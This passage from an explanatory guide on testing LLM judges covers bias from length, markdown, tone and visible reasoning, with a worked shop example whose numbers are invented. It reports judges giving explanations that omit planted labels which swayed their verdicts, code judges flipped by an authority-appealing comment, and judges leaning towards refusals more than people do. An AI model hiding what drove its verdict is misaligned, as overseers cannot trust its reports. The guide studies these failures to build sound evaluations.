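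A team with human labels can add them to the regression. For the shop, the developer could predict the judge's verdict from the manager's label and the length of the assistant's replies. If length still predicts the verdict among conversations with the same label, the judge reacts to something the manager ignored. That might not be length itself, since long conversations, for instance, give the judge more to misread. With only 50 failures and 50 good conversations, the regression would detect only a strong preference.

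### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is an answer and an edited copy that has the same content but differs in one surface feature. If the judge's verdicts differ systematically between originals and copies, the feature must be the cause. Of the three methods, only this one can show cause and effect without a measure of quality. It works for pass/fail judges and for judges that choose between answers.

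This test depends on the rewrite changing nothing else, which is easy for some features and nearly impossible for others. A program can strip bold type and bullet points from a reply without changing the words. Padding requires new sentences, which may blur the point or introduce a mistake. Changing the tone means rewriting the whole answer. Artificial padding may also differ from models' natural wordiness, so a judge that ignores the padding could still reward the wordiness.

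The number of pairs also determines how small a preference the test can detect. A common score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and +1 means the judge always picks the longer answer. A test with 50 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a score of about 0.4, which corresponds to 70% of verdicts for the longer answer and 30% for the shorter. Detecting a score of 0.2 takes about 200 pairs.

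### Why the results on length conflict

Recent studies of whether judges prefer longer answers seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing every pair of answers in both orders, and found almost no length preference in any of them. The correlation between length difference and verdict did not exceed 0.011 for any judge. They conclude that validating a judge no longer requires much attention to length, at least with a standard prompt for comparing answers, and warn against generalising further.

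These correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically put the correlation for a judge that ignored length about 0.016 above or below zero, but the 21 published values average 0.003. The judges also agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs that people didn't call a tie, so their verdicts should reflect at least some of the connection between length and quality that people see.

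One possible explanation is that the two orders cancel each other out. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than Y and the judge picks X both times. When X comes first, the first answer is 100 words longer and wins. When X comes second, the first answer is 100 words shorter and loses. The longer answer won both times. But if a program swaps the second verdict without also swapping the length difference, it records a win for the shorter answer, and the two results cancel. Only verdicts that change with the order would then affect the correlation. That happened on roughly 10% of pairs, which would produce chance correlations of about 0.005, close to the published ones. This explanation is a guess, but whatever the cause, a measure that comes out closer to zero than chance allows can't show that judges are neutral.

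In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used controlled pairs and found large differences between models. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded one, averaging 178, that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie every time. In a second set of 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete.

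| Judge | Score for the longer answer, padded pairs | Picked the complete answer, cut pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rewarded filler. With 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to distinguish from neutrality, and Flash's score is borderline. The scores also depended on the prompt. When Soumik made GPT-4o analyse the answers step by step first, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

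In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so those pairs don't test padding as intended. One of the paper's main claims is also that the judges prefer concise answers, with negative scores "across all models", which contradicts the figures above. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that scored the verdicts by the position of the answers instead of their actual length, so the corrected figures are the ones to rely on. The runs date from April to June 2025, so the models tested are now well over a year old.

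Neither study asked people which length they preferred. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, did, for the spoken answers of voice assistants. They report that judges have a length preference of 17.3 points against 12.9 for people, and call the judges' preference substantially greater. But 17.3 is the figure for one judge out of three:

| | Preferred the longer answer | Preferred the shorter answer | Difference in points |
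|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 |

Length affected Qwen's and GPT-4o's choices about as much as it affected people's, and chance could explain the difference. Gemini departed most clearly from human preference, because length affected its choices much less. Without the human row, Gemini would look like the best judge of the three and the other two would look biased. Du and colleagues used natural answers and measured their length in seconds, so people may have chosen the longer ones for their content.

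### Newer judges may punish padding

The most recent evidence, from Lukassen and colleagues, shows how a test can miss a preference completely. They built on CALM, a collection of tests for biases in LLM judges. GPT-4 Turbo had written two correct answers to each of 500 maths and science questions, one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then padded an answer with sentences that were "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". In one case, it added phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded" to a short calculation of the price of a pen.

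The researchers sent each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once. The effect of a change is then

share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

If a judge changes 12 of 100 verdicts when answers are padded and 9 of 100 when it judges the same answers again unchanged, padding explains about 3 of the changes. Lukassen and colleagues count this difference as a bias only if its whole 95% interval is above 5 verdicts in 100.

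The original CALM test pads only the worse answer, but Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts favouring the padded answer.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
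| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favours padded answers in both columns. The five judges from 2026 seem indifferent to padding in the first column but clearly penalise it in the second. The first column can't show this penalty because these judges picked the worse answer in only 2% to 6% of cases before it was padded, so padding it could hardly lower that rate. Anyone who ran only this original test would have concluded that the judges ignore length. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 beyond the usual inconsistency, and all five judges met the definition of a bias.

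The prompt told every judge not to let length influence its evaluation. That instruction may have biased the judges against long answers, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't run the test without it.

The eight typed decision models reacted less to padding. Three of them (Jev, Kev and D1) were biased against the better answer when it was padded, changing 9 to 14 verdicts in 100. Clef Flash had the opposite bias and was more likely to choose either answer when it was padded.

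*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar shift in reward models, which score answers to train other models. It used school maths problems in which either the concise or the verbose solution was correct. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose but 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did 8 to 25 points better when the correct solution was concise.

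The judges may be right to penalise padding. Most readers dislike filler such as "interestingly enough", and the padded answers had lost some of the clarity that made them better. However, the answers they were compared with were often worse to read. For example, the weaker answer about the pen was written in slang. We would need people's choices between the same pairs to tell whether the judges penalised padding too heavily, and nobody collected them.

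### What the extra words contain

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for much of judges' preference for length. It splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts mainly by adding information, and undesirable answers lost however much information they contained.

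On this view, a judge that picks a longer answer often does so because the answer contains more. The results above fit quite well once we sort them by what the longer answers added:

| Study | What the longer answer added | How the judges reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Soumik, cut pairs | The missing part of the answer | Nearly always chose it |
| Zarei and colleagues | Whatever the model chose to include | Usually chose it |
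| Soumik, padded pairs | Elaboration without new facts | Varied by model |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Redundant sentences | 2026 judges turned away from it |

The account doesn't explain differences between models, such as why Llama rewarded elaboration in the same pairs that left GPT-4o neutral, or why GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded plain repetition. The rows also differ in the age of the judges and the wording of the prompts, so the differences in results can't all be attributed to the content of the extra words.

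*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict given the question. A surprising fact about the warehouse would count as information, even though it doesn't help a customer who asked whether a parcel has shipped. A judge that rewards information in this sense could therefore still pass the five-paragraph replies that the shop's manager dislikes.

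To avoid this effect, Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same range of lengths. This is useful for ranking models on the quality of what they say, but not when the team cares about length itself, because it removes the difference in length that the manager wants to penalise.

### Markdown over plain prose

Formatting had a stronger effect than length on all the judges Soumik tested except Llama, four of the five. For the same 50 questions, each pair presented the same content once in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type, and once as plain prose. Soumik ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The scores are the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

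| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
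| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

With only ten questions per topic, small differences between rows mean little. But the preference is consistently weakest for creative writing, where headings and bullet points are least useful. The judges may therefore be responding partly to real gains in readability, as Soumik acknowledges.

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the version they would rather read in 30 of the pairs. They saw the formatting rendered and chose markdown 57% of the time. The next table gives the judges' figures for the same pairs. Its last column leaves out ties, which Soumik and the volunteer never used.

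| | Markdown | Prose | Markdown, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |

Soumik concludes that GPT-4o matches human preference and that the other four models exceed it by 17 to 40 points. This understates the gap for Llama, because it called about a quarter of the pairs a tie and almost never chose prose in the rest.

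The human figure is rough because it has a margin of error of about 13 points, one of the two people had designed the study, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. The low agreement suggests that people have no strong shared preference here, while four of the judges do. People also see bold type, whereas a language model receives the asterisks that produce it. If the shop's chat window displays those asterisks as they are, customers will see clutter in replies that the judge rates as well formatted.

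### Superficial changes to code

Code offers a cleaner test, because renaming a variable doesn't change whether a program works. If the judge changes its verdict, it has made a mistake, and no survey of human taste is needed to show this. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges decide whether programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go were correct. They then made six types of superficial change to the programs, such as changing variable names, comments or formatting.

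Every judge was susceptible to some changes that made it reject working code and to others that made it accept broken code. For example, one judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted it after Moon and colleagues added a comment that appealed to authority. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The judges remained vulnerable even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring.

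This result suggests that a judge's style preferences can affect its verdict even when the answers differ in quality. Correctness is as objective a criterion as a judge is likely to get, yet superficial features of the code still affected the verdict. Where possible, teams should check code by running it instead of asking a judge.

### Emotional tone

Tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. For 150 of the maths and science questions, they used versions of each answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with the final result unchanged. An angry answer to a question about car prices began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

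When the better answer had an emotional tone, the 2026 LLM judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. The accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. An emotional tone in the worse answer hardly mattered because, as with padding, the judges already rejected that answer nearly every time. Newer models did no better, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least affected, with a drop of 16 points.

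Some of this may not be bias. In these pairs, the better answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and a furious or terrified rewrite can easily lose that advantage. The LLM judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same rewrites, either because those rewrites were worse answers or because they misled the judges in the same way. We can't tell which without human ratings.

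Tone is often part of the quality of a support assistant's answer. A judge of politeness should fail an angry answer, but a judge that checks whether the assistant quoted the right refund shouldn't fail an answer for being angry.

### Testing the shop's judge

The shop's judge has a narrow question and a pass/fail verdict, which makes a controlled test fairly simple:

1. Take the 100 conversations in the development set, half of them missed hand-overs.
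2. Have a model pad the assistant's replies with redundant sentences. Leave the customer's messages and the transfer log alone, and let a program confirm that each reply really is longer.
3. Have the manager read some of the padded conversations to make sure that the labels still apply.
4. Run the judge twice on the original conversations and once on the padded ones.
5. Count the changed verdicts in each direction, separately for failures and good conversations.

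The third step catches rewrites that change too much. If the padded reply offered a transfer that the original didn't, the pair would no longer test length alone. The test uses the development set because the developer will probably revise the judge if the judge fails.

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Original | Original, second run | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
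| Failures caught, of 50 | 47 | 46 | 41 |
| Good conversations passed, of 50 | 48 | 47 | 49 |

The second run changed two verdicts, one in each direction. Padding changed nine, eight of them from FAIL to PASS. The effect of padding is therefore 9 − 2 = 7 verdicts in 100. If padding made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to one among nine changes would occur only about 4% of the time, so the judge probably favours long replies.

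The TPR has dropped from 94% to 82%, because most of the changed verdicts were on real failures that the judge now misses. Raw agreement with the manager has fallen less, from 95% to 90%. If 7.5% of live conversations contain a missed hand-over, the judge would flag 10.8% of the traffic with the original style of reply and 8.0% with padded replies. A model update that only made the assistant wordier would therefore look like an improvement in hand-overs.

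The developer should repeat the test with shorter replies, since the shop's prompt fix shortened them, and with markdown added or removed. Including borderline conversations also helps, because a set of obvious cases can hide a preference that affects many of the difficult ones. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Tone was an exception and overturned even confident verdicts.

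For a judge of overall helpfulness, the manager would also have to grade both versions of each conversation in random order, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version was the original. If padding lowers the manager's pass rate by 20 points and the judge's by 5, the judge is too lenient towards long replies, even though it marks them down.

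## Testing how visible step-by-step reasoning sways the judge

An assistant can tell a customer "You can't return this item", or it can first go through the delivery date, the return period and the condition of the item. These steps make the reply longer, but unlike padding, they also give reasons for the decision. You can test whether they change the judge's verdict by comparing its verdicts on two replies that give the same decision and differ only in whether they include the steps.

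Researchers use the name "chain-of-thought bias" for two different effects. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, apply it to scores that depend on whether "the answer (or the judge)" reasons step by step. Lukassen and colleagues explain that in CALM it concerns only the judge's own reasoning. Researchers can study the judge's reasoning by changing how the judge works while keeping the answers fixed, as Jayarao and colleagues did, or study the reasoning shown in an answer by changing the answer while keeping the judge fixed. A judge that becomes more accurate by reasoning before its verdict may still give too much weight to the reasoning in an answer.

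### When the reasoning should count

Sometimes the user needs the reasoning as well as the answer. A maths tutor that reaches the right number by a wrong method teaches the pupil that method, and an official who refuses a benefit has to give reasons that someone can check. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents correct answers to olympiad problems that rest on faulty steps, which can't be detected by checking only the final answer. In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) draws its grading criteria from court judgments, so that the LLM judge looks for the issues a court would address.

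A judge asked to grade reasoning may still be swayed by its style. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish qualifying exam in public procurement law. The LLM examiner overvalued style and length, and it sometimes gave fatally flawed answers close to a passing score.

In other products only the final answer matters. If a customer asks whether a parcel has shipped, a correct answer with faulty reasoning behind it does little harm. When the judge can't check the answer directly, it may still use the reasoning as a clue, but this helps only if it can tell sound reasoning from reasoning that merely reads well.

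### Showing judges how a model reached its answer

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this with 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (combining several facts), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH500 (competition maths). Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, each with a long chain of reasoning. Ten judges assessed the answers, once with the reasoning and once without. Tu and colleagues count GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges and the other seven as weak.

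The table shows how six of the judges did on Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions. 23% of those answers were correct. The paper reports the judges' mistakes as shares of all answers, which are converted here to TPR (the share of wrong answers caught) and TNR (the share of right answers passed).

| Judge | TPR, answer only | TPR, with reasoning | TNR, answer only | TNR, with reasoning | Youden's J |
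|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 84% | 96% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 26% | 94% | 94% | 0.36 → 0.19 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 81% | 43% | 75% | 85% | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 89% | 83% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 91% | 75% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 91% | 56% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

The weak judges accepted far more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. One question was about the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album and then reasoned from there to a wrong name. Tu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning misleads judges because it stays coherent after an early error.

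The strong judges were more selective. Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 76% to 84%. Tu and colleagues cite gains like this as evidence that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors, but 77% of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more. Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%, and its J fell. Only DeepSeek's J rose, and chance could explain the increase. With Qwen3-14B's answers to the same dataset, seeing the reasoning didn't raise any of the three strong judges' agreement with the labels.

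When most answers are right, raw agreement can rise even as the judge misses more wrong answers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B got 94% of the questions right, leaving 30 wrong answers. As a judge of its own answers, it caught 18 of the 30 without seeing the reasoning and 4 when the reasoning was shown. Its agreement rose from 75% to 95% because it stopped rejecting right answers.

Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 misled even the strong judges. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's TPR fell from 83% to 13%, Claude's from 88% to 37%, and DeepSeek's, on its own reasoning, from 82% to 6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

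To find out what the judges were reacting to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as a remark on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When the sentences came at the start, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's from 24% to 1%. Pass rates usually fell less when the sentences came at the end. Making the sentences false often, but not consistently, lowered pass rates further.

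Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy drive the verdicts. The result also casts doubt on how selective the strong judges are. About 45% of the answers in this experiment were correct, so DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of the correct ones because of a few stray sentences.

The results have two limitations. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so some rejections may only express doubt. They also gave verdicts without reasoning first, and newer judges that do reason might react differently.

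### The same answers with and without an explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested newer models on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. It supplied its step-by-step reasoning for each, and separately a justification written after the answer. Fourteen judges received the image, the question and the answer. These are their average results:

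| What the answer came with | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 76.7% | 0.19 |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 87.4% | 0.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 88.3% | 0.17 |

The explanations made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, and hardly changed how well they told the two apart. A justification written after the answer had almost the same effect as reasoning produced along with it, so the judges weren't responding to signs of how the model had reached its answer.

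Two controls help rule out length as the cause of the judges' leniency. Generic text written as an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter. The leniency came from text that supported the particular answer.

The effect varied by judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught slightly more wrong answers when shown explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. The effect grew when Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single reply, which is how a support assistant normally writes.

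By contrast, Gao and colleagues appear to have found that most judges scored answers slightly lower than the originals when the reasoning was spelled out. They took 50 questions with highly rated answers, had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in 11 ways, one of which spelled out the reasoning, and asked six judges for scores from 1 to 10. The researchers think the extra steps looked like clutter because their rubric stressed correctness and relevance.

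The two results are compatible. The answers with spelled-out reasoning were all meant to be correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether reasoning helps a wrong answer pass. The original answers also averaged about 9 out of 10, which left little room for reasoning to raise the score.

### Do judges notice broken reasoning?

If reasoning counts towards an answer's quality, a judge should mark an answer down when its steps make no sense. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct answers from the set they used for padding. They replaced the better answer in each pair with a version in which GPT-4 Turbo had wrecked the reasoning but kept the conclusion. This made the other answer the better one, so the judge should change its verdict.

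The verdict changed in 62% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 89% to 97% for the five LLM judges from 2026, and 88% to 99% for the typed decision models. The best scores are close to the maximum, which can be below 100% because a case isn't counted as a change if the judge already preferred the other answer and kept its verdict. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 92%, but it had initially chosen the better answer only 94% of the time.

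This was an easy test, however. One of the rewrites works out the price of a pen with "unicorn horns" and the square root of a dragon's scale. Real errors are less obvious. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that leaves out a rule it needs. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined OpenAI's o4-mini's explanations for accepting altered steps in a chain of reasoning. The model tended to affirm that a step "directly follows" without checking it, though it did better when the altered step contained concrete mathematics.

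A judge that can see the steps may still fail to compare them with the reply. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an agent claimed in its reply to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in its records. A judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. Across the altered replies, a judge with access to the steps did no better than one without.

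### Can judges tell which steps mattered?

A judge's critique may credit a right answer to one particular step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how often such a claim would be right. They define a step's importance as

chance of the same final answer after the step − chance before it

To estimate each chance, they had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, a step that suggested checking the problem setup changed nothing. A later, almost identically worded step that suggested checking the coordinates of point A raised the chance from 52% to 94%.

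Only about 2% of the steps in the main test changed the chance by a clear 10 percentage points or more. Judges with up to 32 billion parameters had to pick out these steps from the text. The best untrained judge did better than random guessing, but it scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed, and a sixth on a new set of problems. Training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. When the answer was right, the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score.

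The study did not test the largest models as judges, and most of the reasoning came from small models. A step's importance in this sense also differs from its validity, since an argument may need a step that the model would almost certainly have reached anyway. A judge can therefore help check whether a tutor's steps are correct, even if it can't identify which steps led the model to its answer.

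### A test with three versions of each answer

The shop's hand-over judge receives no reasoning, so suppose the shop builds a second judge to check the assistant's decisions about whether a customer may return an item. Customers have 30 days from delivery, and worn items don't qualify. Code can't settle every case because customers describe the damage in their own words. The shop, its rules and its numbers are invented, as before.

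1. Collect 100 decisions, 50 wrong and 50 right. The manager labels them from the order record and the customer's messages, without seeing any reasoning. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments sway people's sense of what is plausible too.
2. Make three versions of each reply with the same decision: one without reasoning, one with correct reasoning and one with flawed reasoning.
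3. Have the manager check the reasoning in a sample of the replies.
4. Run the judge on all three versions, and twice on the version without reasoning to see how much its verdicts vary by chance.
5. Calculate the TPR and TNR for each version.

The second step takes some care when the decision is wrong, because correct reasoning can't support it. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a return. In the correct version, it notes that the parcel arrived on 3 March and the customer wrote on 28 March, within the 30-day limit, but refuses anyway. In the flawed version, it counts from the order date of 20 February, finds that 36 days have passed and refuses. The first version tests whether the judge notices that the decision contradicts the reasoning, and the second tests whether the judge misses the mistake because the argument is tidy.

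If you plant one known error in each flawed version, you know what the judge should find. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to test judges of software security analyses. The manager's check matters because models don't always write the flaw they were asked for, or recognise it afterwards. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write flawed reasoning for a correct answer and then judge it themselves. Agreement averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

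Suppose the shop gets these results:

| Version | Wrong decisions caught, of 50 | Right decisions passed, of 50 | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 40 | 43 | 80% | 86% |
| No reasoning, second run | 39 | 43 | 78% | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 46 | 47 | 92% | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 27 | 38 | 54% | 76% |

The judge follows correct reasoning well, even when that reasoning contradicts the decision. Flawed reasoning makes it pass 23 wrong decisions instead of 10. If 15 verdicts changed from FAIL to PASS and 2 from PASS to FAIL, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The judge also gives FAIL to more correct decisions when the reasoning is flawed, which is a mistake if only the decision counts.

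In live traffic, right decisions will mostly come with correct reasoning and wrong ones with flawed reasoning, so the relevant rates are a TNR of 94% and a TPR of 54%. If 10% of decisions are wrong, adding reasoning to the replies raises the judge's raw agreement with the manager from 85% to 90%, but the judge misses 46% of wrong decisions, up from 20%. It also flags only 11% of replies, down from 21%, so the assistant appears to have improved even though its decisions are the same.

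If the shop also wants customers to get a correct explanation, every reply with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, including the 50 with the right decision. The judge flagged only 12 of those 50. Its prompt covered only the decision, so the developer would have to add incorrect explanations to the definition of a failure and rerun the test.

The flaws should range from obvious to subtle, with separate results for each kind. A judge may catch a wrong date every time and still overlook a missing condition, such as whether the item is worn. A fourth version with generic filler of the same length would show whether the judge is reacting to the argument or only to the extra words.

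## Finding preferences nobody listed and reducing their effect

Testing a judge with padded replies and flawed reasoning reveals only the preferences that somebody thought to test. The shop's judge might also react to a customer's spelling, to swearing, or to something nobody would think of. Reading the judge's critiques or asking it what influenced the verdict may not reveal these preferences, because judges' explanations often omit the features that changed their verdicts.

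### Why asking the judge isn't enough

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) planted irrelevant features and checked whether judges mentioned them. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added two invented labels to each pair, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)". The labels described the text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Six judges chose the better text and gave a short reason, then did so again with the two labels swapped.

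The verdict shift is the difference between how often a judge picks the first text under one labelling and under the other. In an earlier version of the study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o picked the first story 77% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 61% of the time with the dates swapped, a shift of 16 points. At least 16 verdicts in 100 must have changed, and more may have, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

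The table shows the shifts for stories. The share of explanations that mentioned the label is in brackets.

| Judge | Towards the newer story | Towards the educated author | Towards a human author over an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
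| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved 71 points towards stories labelled as new, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Across all six features, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for the Reddit answers. Judges mentioned the label in 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for the Reddit answers.

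Mentioning a factor in an explanation isn't good evidence that it influenced the verdict either. On the Reddit answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, and its verdicts didn't shift. A developer who searched the explanations for bias would have investigated ethnicity and missed the dates.

The judges may have failed to mention the labels partly because the prompt asked why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on the text rather than its label. A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but that hardly justifies a 71-point shift on stories. With 100 pairs, shifts of a few points, such as those for gender, could be due to chance. All six judges are old models.

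Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a fuller account of what influenced a model's decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason step by step about job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a fatal problem in one and acceptable in the other. Grading replies is a different task from deciding on loans, but the shop's judge also reads a text, answers yes or no and gives a plausible reason.

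### Letting a program search

Wedgwood and colleagues look for preferences in the verdicts themselves. They combined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers and removed questions with an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 pairs. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged every pair. The search for features went like this:

1. Turn both answers into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
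2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a few features, here about 4 out of 32. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable contrast.
3. Show a language model the five pairs in which a feature is strongest, and have it describe the contrast in words.
4. Give the description to a second model, along with 100 other pairs in which the feature is strong. If that model can't tell which answer fits the description better, discard the description.
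5. Estimate how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, for the judges and for people.

The last step uses a regression for each feature:

chance that an answer wins = σ(α + β · *D* + γ · *x*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *D* is 1 if the answer has more of the feature than its rival and 0 if it has less, and *x* is the difference in length. The feature's effect is the average change in the predicted probability when *D* changes from 0 to 1 and *x* stays the same. The formula doesn't hold other features fixed, so if two features tend to occur together, each one's estimated effect will include part of the other's.

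All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. The judges were also more favourable to refusals than people were. Complying with an inappropriate or harmful request lowered an answer's chances by about six points more with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. The main attraction of the method is that it can find preferences few teams would have thought to test for, such as the one for measurable processes.

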